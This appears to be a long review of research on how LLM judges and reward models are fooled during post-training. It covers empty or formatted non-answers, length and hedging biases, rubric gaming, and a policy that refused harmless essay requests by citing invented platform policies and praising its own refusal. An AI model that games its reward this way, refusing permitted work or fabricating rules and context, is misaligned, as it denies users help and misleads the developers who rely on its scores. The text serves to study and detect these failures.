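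Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge with examples of answers that stop too soon. They started with 160,000 examples that an earlier project had used to train a judge, each containing a question, a correct answer, a response and a verdict. For 20,000 of these, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step response and kept only its first sentence, which typically announced what the solution would need to find. They labeled every fragment wrong and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test replies appeared among the fragments.

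The repaired judge accepted 0.1 percent of the empty replies on average, and never more than 2.9 percent. Its agreement with people matched GPT-4o's.

Ordinary training as a judge removed most of the weakness, and adding the cut-off answers removed most of what remained. The earlier project's judge, Multi-sub RM, started from the same model and was trained on the same 160,000 examples without the cut-off answers. It accepted 1.1 percent of the empty replies on average and 11.5 percent at worst, compared with 12.6 and 31.0 percent for the model before any training as a judge.

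The verdicts in those 160,000 examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, the same judge that the policy had fooled. Its verdicts on ordinary responses were apparently good enough to train a smaller model that was harder to fool.

There was little sign that adding 20,000 wrong answers had made the judge too strict. On VerifyBench, a test of judges that compare responses with known answers, the repaired judge was right 94.5 percent of the time and Multi-sub RM 95.0 percent. On a harder version, they scored 84.4 and 82.5 percent respectively.

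A policy in training can try phrases that aren't on any list. Zhao and colleagues easily found new ones by searching for phrases similar in meaning to those that had already fooled judges. "Mental process", for example, fooled GPT-4o on 16.1 percent of grade-school problems. They also suggest testing phrases that usually come at the end of a solution, such as remarks about having checked the result. In another experiment, a policy learned to use roughly this kind of remark.

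### Refusals that praise themselves

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied judges for tasks with no known correct answer, such as writing an essay. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then used these models as judges to train policies. Some judges gave a score directly, while others had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned in writing first.

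Policies trained with judges that scored directly eventually earned close to the maximum score in training, while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. When policies were trained with reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose along with the training scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly.

A policy model based on Llama-3.1-8B appeared to succeed, but when Liu and colleagues read its answers, they found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it refused, citing a supposed platform policy against writing essays. It then added text that made the response appear to have ended, an assessment praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The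 same strategy appeared throughout the 100 examples they read.

In its reasoning about the essay request, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real. It concluded that the request was forbidden and the refusal was correct, so it gave the refusal a 9. The researchers had already included rules against such tricks in the judge's instructions. They tried several further changes, including rules aimed at this pattern, but the judge still missed it.

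The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, higher than Gemini 2.5's 85.2 percent, but only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's other set, hard prompts.

### Was it the refusal that scored?

These answers combined refusal, invented rules and self-praise, so the result doesn't show that the judges favored refusal by itself. A bare "I can't help with that" contains no invented policy for a judge to accept as real.

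A second experiment suggests that refusing wasn't essential to scoring well. Liu and colleagues trained another Llama-3.1-8B policy with a reasoning judge that compared two answers at a time. This policy scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The researchers don't list refusal among its main patterns, which were false signals that the text had ended, repeated self-praise, and extra requirements that it attributed to the user and then met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as genuine and mark down the other answer for missing them.

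Both policies used self-praise and made-up context, so these are the more likely source of the high scores. Rescoring the refusals with the other parts removed would test this directly.

The refusals were also long, with a few sentences of refusal followed by a lengthy justification. A developer who monitored only the length of the answers might not have noticed that the user received no essay.

The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, was the stronger model meant to expose reward hacking, but the policy fooled it too. The training judges had learned to imitate its reasoning, which may be why the same trick worked on both. When the researchers trained judges without that reasoning, the policies fooled only the training judge, and gpt-oss-120b's ratings fell. Yet the 4-billion-weight judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well whether trained with or without the reasoning, scoring 85.9 and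 85.1 respectively, where 100 is perfect agreement.

### How judges and users rate ordinary refusals

Refusals without such tricks give better evidence of what judges prefer. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of answers that users had already judged on Chatbot Arena. On that website, users see two models' answers to their own prompt and pick the better one. A classifier sorted the refusals into ethical ones, which cite harm or rules, and technical ones, which cite a limitation such as lacking current information.

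Ethical refusals won 8 percent of comparisons judged by users, 31 percent of those judged by GPT-4o and 27 percent by Llama. But the models declared far fewer ties than users did, which inflates the win rates for every type of response they judged. The table, calculated from Pasch's figures, leaves out ties and gives the share of the remaining comparisons that each type of response won.

| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
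|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

GPT-4o and Llama were both more lenient than users toward ethical refusals, but not toward technical ones. After adjusting for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of competing response, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. For technical refusals, the figures were 20, 20 and 29.

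"I don't know" is more like a technical refusal than an ethical one. If the pattern carries over, a general-purpose judge would give a policy little reward for admitting it doesn't know something and more for objecting to the question.

The gap doesn't prove that the model judges are wrong. Someone who asked for help with something dangerous may dislike a proper refusal, and the analysis doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Pasch takes no position on how often a model should refuse. Refusals lost more often than they won with all three kinds of rater, so a policy that refused everything would score badly. The danger arises on particular prompts where the judge prefers the refusal and most users would not.

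In many such cases, users want something between an answer and a refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) had 480 people evaluate 3,840 responses and compared their preferences with the behavior of nine language models and the scores of six reward models. Whatever the reason behind the request, people preferred partial compliance, meaning general information without details someone could act on. The language models tended to refuse outright or with an explanation, and the reward models reinforced both.

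More recent models still tend to give the kind of refusal that Pasch's users liked least. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 responses with the help of GPT-5.5 and found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds. Training on lenient judges' scores could have contributed, but so could the developers' guidelines.

### Overcautious reward models

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, list overcautious and excessively redundant answers as typical results of training too long against a flawed reward model. They attribute the problem partly to reward models that rely on features that happen to accompany the preferred answers in their training data but aren't why people preferred them.

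A reward model could easily learn such a feature from safety data. If the better answer in nearly every training pair about violence is a refusal, the model may learn to score refusals higher whenever a prompt contains the word "kill". A language model trained against this reward model could then produce refusals like the one given to the user who wanted to kill a Linux process.

OpenAI's safe-completions method, which it used to train GPT-5, is a response to refusals of this kind. Earlier safety training taught models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. The new method, described in the 2025 paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead bases the reward on the content of the answer. It penalizes answers that violate the safety policy and rewards others according to how helpful they are. A refusal can still earn points for helpfulness if it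 gives useful reasons and offers safe alternatives. OpenAI reports that the method made its models safer and more helpful, with the clearest safety gains on requests that could serve good or bad purposes.

Such a reward gives a low score to a bare refusal of a harmless request, because the refusal is safe but unhelpful. But the method still relies on a judge to recognize helpfulness. A judge that accepts an invented policy as real, as gpt-oss-120b did, could rate the refusal as the most helpful answer that policy allows.

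### Judges that mark down uncertainty

Some judges penalize hedging heavily. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content.

In one test, the judge saw a question, the correct answer and a response, and decided whether the response was right. In the other, it chose between a correct and an incorrect response. The table gives the share of correct decisions. The middle column covers 844 correct answers from GPT-4. In the last column, the incorrect response was never hedged.

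| Judge | Accepts a correct answer: plain → hedged | Picks the correct response: plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

GPT-4-turbo was the only judge that became more likely to accept a hedged answer, and only in the first test. Hedging barely affected people who did the first test on a sample of 100 responses. Their decisions were correct 87.3 percent of the time on plain answers and 87.0 percent of the time on hedged ones. The researchers didn't run the second test with people.

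The penalty can reverse a ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6 percent of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, those answers won only 22.8 percent of the time.

GPT-4o also accepted fewer of GPT-4's incorrect answers when they were hedged (11.4 percent) than when they were plain (17.9 percent). A policy trained on such verdicts would get more reward for sounding certain whether or not it was right, so training would remove its honest hedges along with its evasive ones.

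### Judges that prefer hedges

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, November 2026) found the opposite in VLFeedback, a collection of answers about images that GPT-4V had rated. In pairs of answers whose word counts differed by at most 15 percent, the answers GPT-4V preferred contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the ones it rejected. Hedges appeared in 60.6 percent of the preferred answers and 55.5 percent of the rejected ones, so most of the difference came from answers that hedged repeatedly.

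The researchers then used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on preferences based on GPT-4V's ratings. Across three tests, its answers contained 2.3 times as many hedges as before. On one test, the share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 79 to 98 percent. The counts aren't adjusted for length, so longer answers could explain part of the increase.

By one measure, the model said more. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, the share of pictured objects it mentioned rose from 51.8 to 54.3 percent, and the share of answers with an invented object fell from 35.6 to 32.7 percent. Many of the words counted as hedges, such as "suggesting" and "indicating", often introduce an inference about the scene. For example, a caption that says people are smiling, "suggesting a celebration", adds a weak claim that they are celebrating.

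Liang and colleagues also edited 96 answers and gave the original and edited versions to three newer judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. All three gave the edited versions slightly higher scores on average, by 0.17 to 0.20 points. Each also flagged one to three fewer answers as containing invented content. But the edits added hedges, a stock opening and a sentence of filler, so this test doesn't show which of the three the judges rewarded.

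To avoid the judge's preference for hedges, the researchers replaced the judge with a score based on the model's internal activations. The score estimates what share of the concepts in an answer also appear in the image. The answers chosen using this score contained almost exactly as many hedges as the rejected ones.

Like factual precision, this score can reward mentioning fewer things. After training on the new preferences, LLaVA-1.5-7B invented objects in 17.2 percent of its AMBER answers, down from 35.6 percent, but it also mentioned fewer of the real objects, 48.0 percent instead of 51.8 percent. In another run, the model trained on pairs of its own answers, which differed less in length, and mentioned 51.0 percent of the real objects. Length differences in the first set of pairs may therefore have caused much of the drop.

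### Why the hedging results differ

The two studies count different things as hedges. "I'm not sure, but the first prime after 50 is 53" expresses doubt but still makes the same claim. "There appears to be a dog" makes a weaker claim, which can be true even if the picture only shows something that looks like a dog, so a judge that checks for invented objects has less reason to mark this kind of sentence wrong.

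Another difference is that the judges in the factual test could compare each response with the correct answer, and hedging did not improve the match. Without a correct answer, GPT-4V had to judge how well a description fitted a picture, where cautious wording can look like careful observation.

The 2024 study is better controlled because it compared the same answer with and without hedges. VLFeedback's pairs contain different answers, often from different models, and matching them for length doesn't control for accuracy. If the more accurate models in the collection also hedged more, GPT-4V could have preferred their answers for their accuracy.

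The age of the judges may matter too. In the 2024 study, larger and more capable judges were generally less affected by hedges, and the strongest one tested was GPT-4o. GPT-4o marked down uncertain answers, and the newer judges in the image study may not, but the only test of them mixed hedges with other changes.

Given these differences, an error-seeking judge may not always reward hedging. The evidence suggests that a policy trained on short factual questions with known answers would learn to drop "I'm not sure" even when it was true. The same training method could teach a policy to write "appears to be" about a clearly visible dog if the task were describing images with no reference answer.

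## Judges that reward saying more

Many judges push policies toward longer answers, as e-rater did with essays. The best-known cause is length bias, a judge's tendency to score longer answers higher whether or not they are better. Rubric judges also lead policies to write longer answers, mainly because rubrics list so many things to include.

### Length bias in early reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined what policies learned from the reward models of the time. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on questions answered from the web, technical questions and general conversation. To separate the effect of length from that of other factors, they sorted answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

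They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|. The reward is highest for answers of exactly L tokens, and they set L above the starting model's average length. The win rates measure how often a panel of simulated human raters, built on OpenAI models, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Task | Average tokens, before → after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
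|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as the reward models, but the raters didn't always prefer longer answers. On the web questions, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of the time, while answers from the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

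The bias probably came from the training data. In the preference data that *RRM* (2024) analyzed, the preferred answer was the longer one about 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a reward model that could detect only which answer was longer would fit such data best by scoring the longer one about 0.4 points higher. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the web data by length, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, so the original model had apparently learned little besides length.

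*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that reward model scores rose steeply with length among short answers, leveled off among longer ones, and sometimes declined slightly among the longest.

### Newer judges differ

Developers have since tried to remove length bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. They paired each wrong answer with a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and with an expanded version of that correct answer (about 480 words). An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was expanded. Several newer models chose the expanded version less often than the short one, and sometimes preferred the wrong answer to it. If the expansion introduced mistakes, some of this penalty was deserved.

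All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. A policy trained on one of them would therefore probably give answers that sound more certain, though they could become longer or shorter depending on the reward model.

Penalizing length can have a similar effect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the newer reward models and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the trained model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Neither of these last two changes occurred without the length penalty. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

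Prompted LLM judges also disagree about length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges preferred the longer of two summaries in about 74 percent of the pairs they decided, although it averaged only 13 or 14 words more. The longer summaries may have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) controlled for this by comparing answers with expanded versions that were no better. Two Gemini judges and a Llama judge favored the expanded versions, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. A Claude judge slightly favored the originals, at −0.12. All of these judges usually preferred a complete answer to one cut short.

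### Rewards with no cost for extra words

A reward that counts only what an answer includes can produce long answers even if the judge has no bias toward length, because adding material can raise the score but never lower it. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions in a video and earns points for matching a reference list. The metric did not account for synonyms or penalize extra guesses, so the model produced long lists of emotion words.

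In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. A judge scored each reply on how closely it matched the meaning of the person's actual words and how much of their information it contained. Scores rose throughout training, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 when the model could reason before replying. The replies also grew wordy, with needless affirmations and tangents.

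Two people then compared model replies with the real ones and picked the more natural reply in each pair. They chose the untrained model's reply 36.5 percent of the time and never chose a reply from the judge-trained models. The judge's criteria covered whether anything was missing from a reply, but not whether a person would have said so much.

### The Scale AI rubric study

The most detailed evidence comes from the data company Scale AI. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a judge decided whether each rubric criterion was true of an answer. The reward was

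(positive weights of criteria met + absolute negative weights of criteria not met) / (sum of all absolute weights).

Desirable features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. Suppose a rubric has three desirable features worth 5, 3 and 2 points and one fault worth −2. An answer with all three features and no fault gets 12/12, because avoiding the fault earns 2 points. An answer with all three features and the fault gets 10/12, and a blank answer gets 2/12.

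Every criterion in the study's training data had a positive weight, and rules against faults were written as desirable features, such as containing no incorrect medical statements. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Those that required correctness or the absence of something carried 8.6 percent. A blank answer that satisfied every criterion of the second kind would earn about 9 percent of the points, while the untrained model's answers earned about 29 percent.

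Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times as long with gpt-oss-120b.

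Even with the stronger judge, training improved how well the answers met the rubrics but not their overall quality. The reference judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The table gives the reference judges' average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column covers HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions that the researchers didn't use in training.

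| Quality | Study's test questions, before → after | HealthBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

On the study's own questions, completeness rose by 1.07 points and conciseness fell by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On HealthBench it grew only from 2,067 to 3,444, and the ratings fell less.

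The instructions for judging without rubrics may have exaggerated the decline. They included a separate conciseness rating and a rule that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The factual rating also depended on the number of errors, so a longer answer could be rated lower even if no larger share of its claims was false. The study's figures suggest this happened, because as answers to the same prompt met more of the criteria for including things, the number of false claims tended to rise but the share did not. The longer answers were probably less pleasant to read, but their factual precision may have changed little.

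### Is the balance of the rubric to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' emphasis on inclusion led to the longer answers, but they call their evidence correlational. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answer length rose with the share of inclusion criteria met, but not with the share of avoidance criteria met. They didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance, which would have tested the explanation directly, and they ran each setting only once.

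The later paper *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tried changing the weights and rated how appropriate a model's medical answers were. The untrained model scored 54.1, and a model trained on reweighted rubrics scored 25.3. Making the answers 42 percent shorter didn't help either. But training a model to imitate example answers from the same rubric collection raised the score to 66.3.

The paper therefore attributes the problem to adding up points for separate criteria, and treats length as a symptom. An answer can gain points for each required item without working as a whole. This makes a simple explanation based on the 90.2 percent figure less convincing, though a different reweighting might have worked better. Fixing a rubric also involves considering how the judge combines the criteria.

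### Headings that made wrong answers pass

Formatting can raise scores as well. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text, exclamation marks and the number of paragraphs among the features that can sway reward models. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, April 2026) describes a training run in which formatting helped a policy get credit for wrong answers.

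Su trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B learned only from questions that require combining facts, and GPT-4o compared each response with the known answer. After about 400 updates, the model's scores rose sharply, even on SimpleQA, which was not part of its training. Its responses now had headings, bullet points, bold text and invented "Key context" sections.

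On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3 percent of the responses correct, but only 6.7 percent contained the reference answer. A text match can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap on short factual questions. Five repeated gradings by GPT-4o gave between 32 and 34 percent, so its high score was not due to chance in a single grading.

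To isolate the effect of formatting, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure responses without changing their answers. The untrained model's score rose from 5.3 to 17.3 percent, or to 20.0 percent when GPT-5 did the restructuring. These gains could partly reflect corrections that the stronger models made while rewriting. A program that added only headings and bullet points would give a cleaner test.

The other 15 runs showed no such jump. Su then replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line version and did not see the problem again. GPT-4o was given the correct answer, as were the judges that accepted "Solution" as a complete response. A judge that sometimes fails to compare the response with the answer can reward an elaborate wrong answer as well as an empty one. Which kind a policy learns may depend on which it happens to write first.

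### How the algorithm changes length

The training algorithm can lengthen answers even when the judge's scores don't depend on length. One cause is that GRPO averages over an answer's tokens, which makes the per-token penalty smaller for long wrong answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same averaging in five popular open-source PPO implementations, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

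They removed this averaging, along with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. When they used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, the model's wrong answers were much shorter than with ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy was similar. Because they made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

Averaging over tokens also favors short correct answers, so its net effect on length depends on how often the policy succeeds. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that answers get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low. In GSPO, a variant of GRPO, a stricter limit on updates gives correct answers most of the influence, and answers tend to keep shrinking.

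Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, show how negative rewards can lengthen answers in PPO. Let R be the final reward minus the reward that PPO's additional network predicted just before the end. If the network's predictions barely change from token to token, a token k places before the end gets credit of about

λ^k × R,

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, often 0.95. In a long answer these credits add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R, regardless of length. Averaged over T tokens, the credit is 20R/T. If R is −0.5, this comes to −0.01 for 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for 10,000, so PPO favors longer failures. If R is positive, it favors shorter successes. With λ = 1 the average is R at any length, but errors in the network's predictions then grow with length and make training less stable.

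The researchers tested this on four olympiad problems that a small reasoning model always failed. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, so a longer answer could not score higher. The model's answers still grew longer, and the PPO loss fell as they did.

GRPO had the opposite effect on four olympiad problems that the model couldn't solve, making answers much shorter instead of longer. All the answers tied, so the advantages were zero and only the KL penalty remained. Answers soon fell below 80 tokens, probably because short answers accumulate less of this penalty.

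On problems the model could sometimes solve, both algorithms shortened its answers as accuracy rose. After PPO training on eight such problems, the average length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. Average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.4 percent because of a large gain on one multiple-choice test, while accuracy on the three mathematics benchmarks fell by one to three points.

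Fatemi and colleagues dispute the explanation based on dividing by length. They point out that a longer answer also has more tokens to add up, so the division alone doesn't make its total penalty smaller. They argue instead that a negative advantage makes the policy less likely to stop where it stopped before. Both explanations predict longer wrong answers, and both could be partly right.

Most of the tokens in these experiments are reasoning before the final answer. A policy can reason for 10,000 tokens and then give the user a single number, so longer output doesn't necessarily give the user more information.

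### What decides the direction

When each answer gets one score from a judge, a rough calculation can predict whether another sentence pays. Its value is

(chance of meeting a new criterion × points for it) − (chance of being false × chance the judge notices × penalty).

The Scale AI rubrics averaged 26 criteria per prompt, so a typical criterion was worth about 4 percent of the reward. If an added sentence has a 20 percent chance of meeting another criterion, it gains an average of 0.8 points out of 100. If it also has a 30 percent chance of being false, and the judge catches half of all errors and deducts 4 points for each one it catches, the sentence loses an average of 0.6 points. Adding it therefore raises the expected reward by 0.2 points.

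The same sentence would lose 0.4 points if the judge noticed every error, because the expected penalty would double to 1.2. With a critic that gives no credit for content, it would lose points in both cases. A rubric can also strengthen the policy's incentive to keep adding sentences, because once an answer has failed the correctness criterion for one false statement, a second doesn't lower its score on that criterion any further.

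*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that when the reward depended only on the outcome, responses shrank almost to nothing because the model skipped its reasoning. When the model also earned credit from rubrics and had no length penalty, its responses grew without limit.

The judge's ability to detect faults is just as important, because a policy risks little by adding claims if the judge misses errors, or by leaving things out if it misses omissions. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges that compared answers about images tended to prefer the more informative one. They were right more than 65 percent of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32 percent of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50 percent, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Training a policy on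 such verdicts would tend to reward added detail whether or not it matched the image. The process reward models that approved of "Thank you." had the opposite weakness, since they failed to detect that the solution was missing.

The algorithm matters most when the judge's scores don't distinguish between answers, as on the olympiad problems. If nearly every attempt at a task fails, a developer can't predict from the reward alone whether answers will grow or shrink. The change in length also depends on λ, the KL penalty, and whether the code divides by length.

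## How to detect a judge that rewards saying less

Testing for such a judge is cheapest before training, because the tests need only a few hundred answers and cost far less than a failed training run.

### Probing the judge before training

The developer takes a few hundred answers that the untrained policy gave to training prompts and has people, or a careful fact checker, mark each sentence as right or wrong. The judge scores each answer, the developer changes it in one way, and the judge scores it again. Scoring some answers twice without changing them shows how much the score varies by chance.

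| Change to the answer | What a sound judge does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a correct, relevant sentence | Lowers the score | Effects that depend on how good the rest of the answer is |
| Add a hedge | Raises the score of wrong answers, but not of right ones | Hedges worded differently |
| Keep only the first quarter, half or three quarters | Gives higher scores to longer portions | Short answers that end neatly |
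| Replace every answer with one fixed text | Scores it far below the policy's real answers | Texts that nobody thought to try |

The deletion test also shows how cautious the judge is likely to make the policy. If deleting a wrong sentence raises the score by 0.4 on average and deleting a right one lowers it by 0.1, this is net scoring with a penalty of 4, and the policy does best by leaving out any claim it is less than 80 percent sure of. If deleting right sentences doesn't lower the score at all, the policy gains nothing by keeping them.

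The implied penalty can depend on the answer being tested. With a judge that computes factual precision, it equals the number of correct claims divided by the number of wrong ones. The penalty is 1 for an answer with five correct claims and five wrong ones, but 9 for an answer with nine correct claims and one wrong one. Such a judge rewards omission most when the model is already accurate, so the developer should test good and bad answers separately.

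The hedging test needs both right and wrong answers, because a policy often can't predict whether its answer will be right. If a hedge lowers a right answer's score by 0.1 points and raises a wrong one's by 0.3, hedging raises the expected score when the policy is less than 75 percent confident, which is reasonable behavior. If hedges raise both scores, the policy scores best by hedging everything. If they lower both, as they did with GPT-4o in the 2024 test of "I'm not sure, but", it scores best by never hedging. The developer should also try hedges that weaken the claim itself, such as "there appears to be", since judges may score the two kinds differently.

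When cutting answers short, the developer should end them at a full sentence and tell the judge that nothing follows. Otherwise the judge may penalize the broken sentence rather than the missing content, and a policy would soon learn to avoid broken sentences.

### One answer to every question

The easiest test is to submit the same answer to every prompt, such as a blank response, "I don't know", a polite refusal with a reason, or a safe general remark. The developer compares each one's average score with that of the policy's real answers, first on all prompts and then on only the hard ones, where the real answers usually score lower.

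*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question scores as perfectly truthful. The researchers point this out and also measure whether answers are informative. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) reprints instructions for people grading such answers, in which "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative, while "7 years of bad luck", as an answer to what happens if you smash a mirror, is informative but not truthful. A judge trained only on truthfulness would give a constant "No comment" full marks, while one that also required informativeness would give it none.

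A constant answer can also do well on tests meant to measure overall quality. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), researchers submitted the same irrelevant text in reply to every prompt on three benchmarks with model judges. It won 86.5 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after an adjustment for length, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. They didn't need to see the benchmarks' prompts to write the text.

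This text was crafted to fool the judges, so the result doesn't show that they favor short or empty answers. A developer who had tried only "I don't know" on these benchmarks might have found nothing wrong. But a policy is unlikely to find such an elaborate trick by chance, so a judge's acceptance of some text doesn't show that training will produce it.

### Which weakness the policy will find

In November 2026 Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a way to predict this. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They therefore multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure:

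exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts.

The tricks were 14 kinds of non-answer to mathematics problems, such as a lone "{", "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The researchers submitted each trick to the judge as the answer to 471 problems to measure how often the judge accepted it. They also sampled 4,000 of the policy's answers to problems of a given difficulty to measure how often it used the tricks.

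The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced these tricks on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and it exploited none of them in three runs without further preparation. The researchers therefore mixed the tricks into its earlier training at different rates, then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. They counted a trick as exploited if the share of test answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points.

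The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. In six more runs, the researchers planted only two tricks, chosen so that the more frequent one was less acceptable to the judge. The table gives the number of runs in which each measure picked out the trick the policy exploited first.

| Measure | Main runs | Two-trick runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
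| How often the policy uses it | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge had an accuracy of 0.98, while the model it was built from, also used as a judge, had 0.93. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one.

All the exploitation happened on problems the policy usually got wrong. On these problems, an accepted trick was often one of the few rewarded answers in its group of eight, so GRPO gave it about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems. A trick also has to pass more often than the policy's ordinary answers. In one run, the judge accepted a trick 30 percent of the time and ordinary answers 26 percent, but the policy didn't adopt the trick.

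Exposure predicts only which trick the policy exploits first. In three of the six two-trick runs, the policy later switched to the other trick, which the judge accepted more often. Fixing a single weakness may not help for long. The researchers repeated four runs with one trick blocked by a fixed rule, and exposure correctly predicted which trick the policy would exploit instead in three of them. In two of the four runs, the blocked trick was the one the policy had originally exploited, and blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

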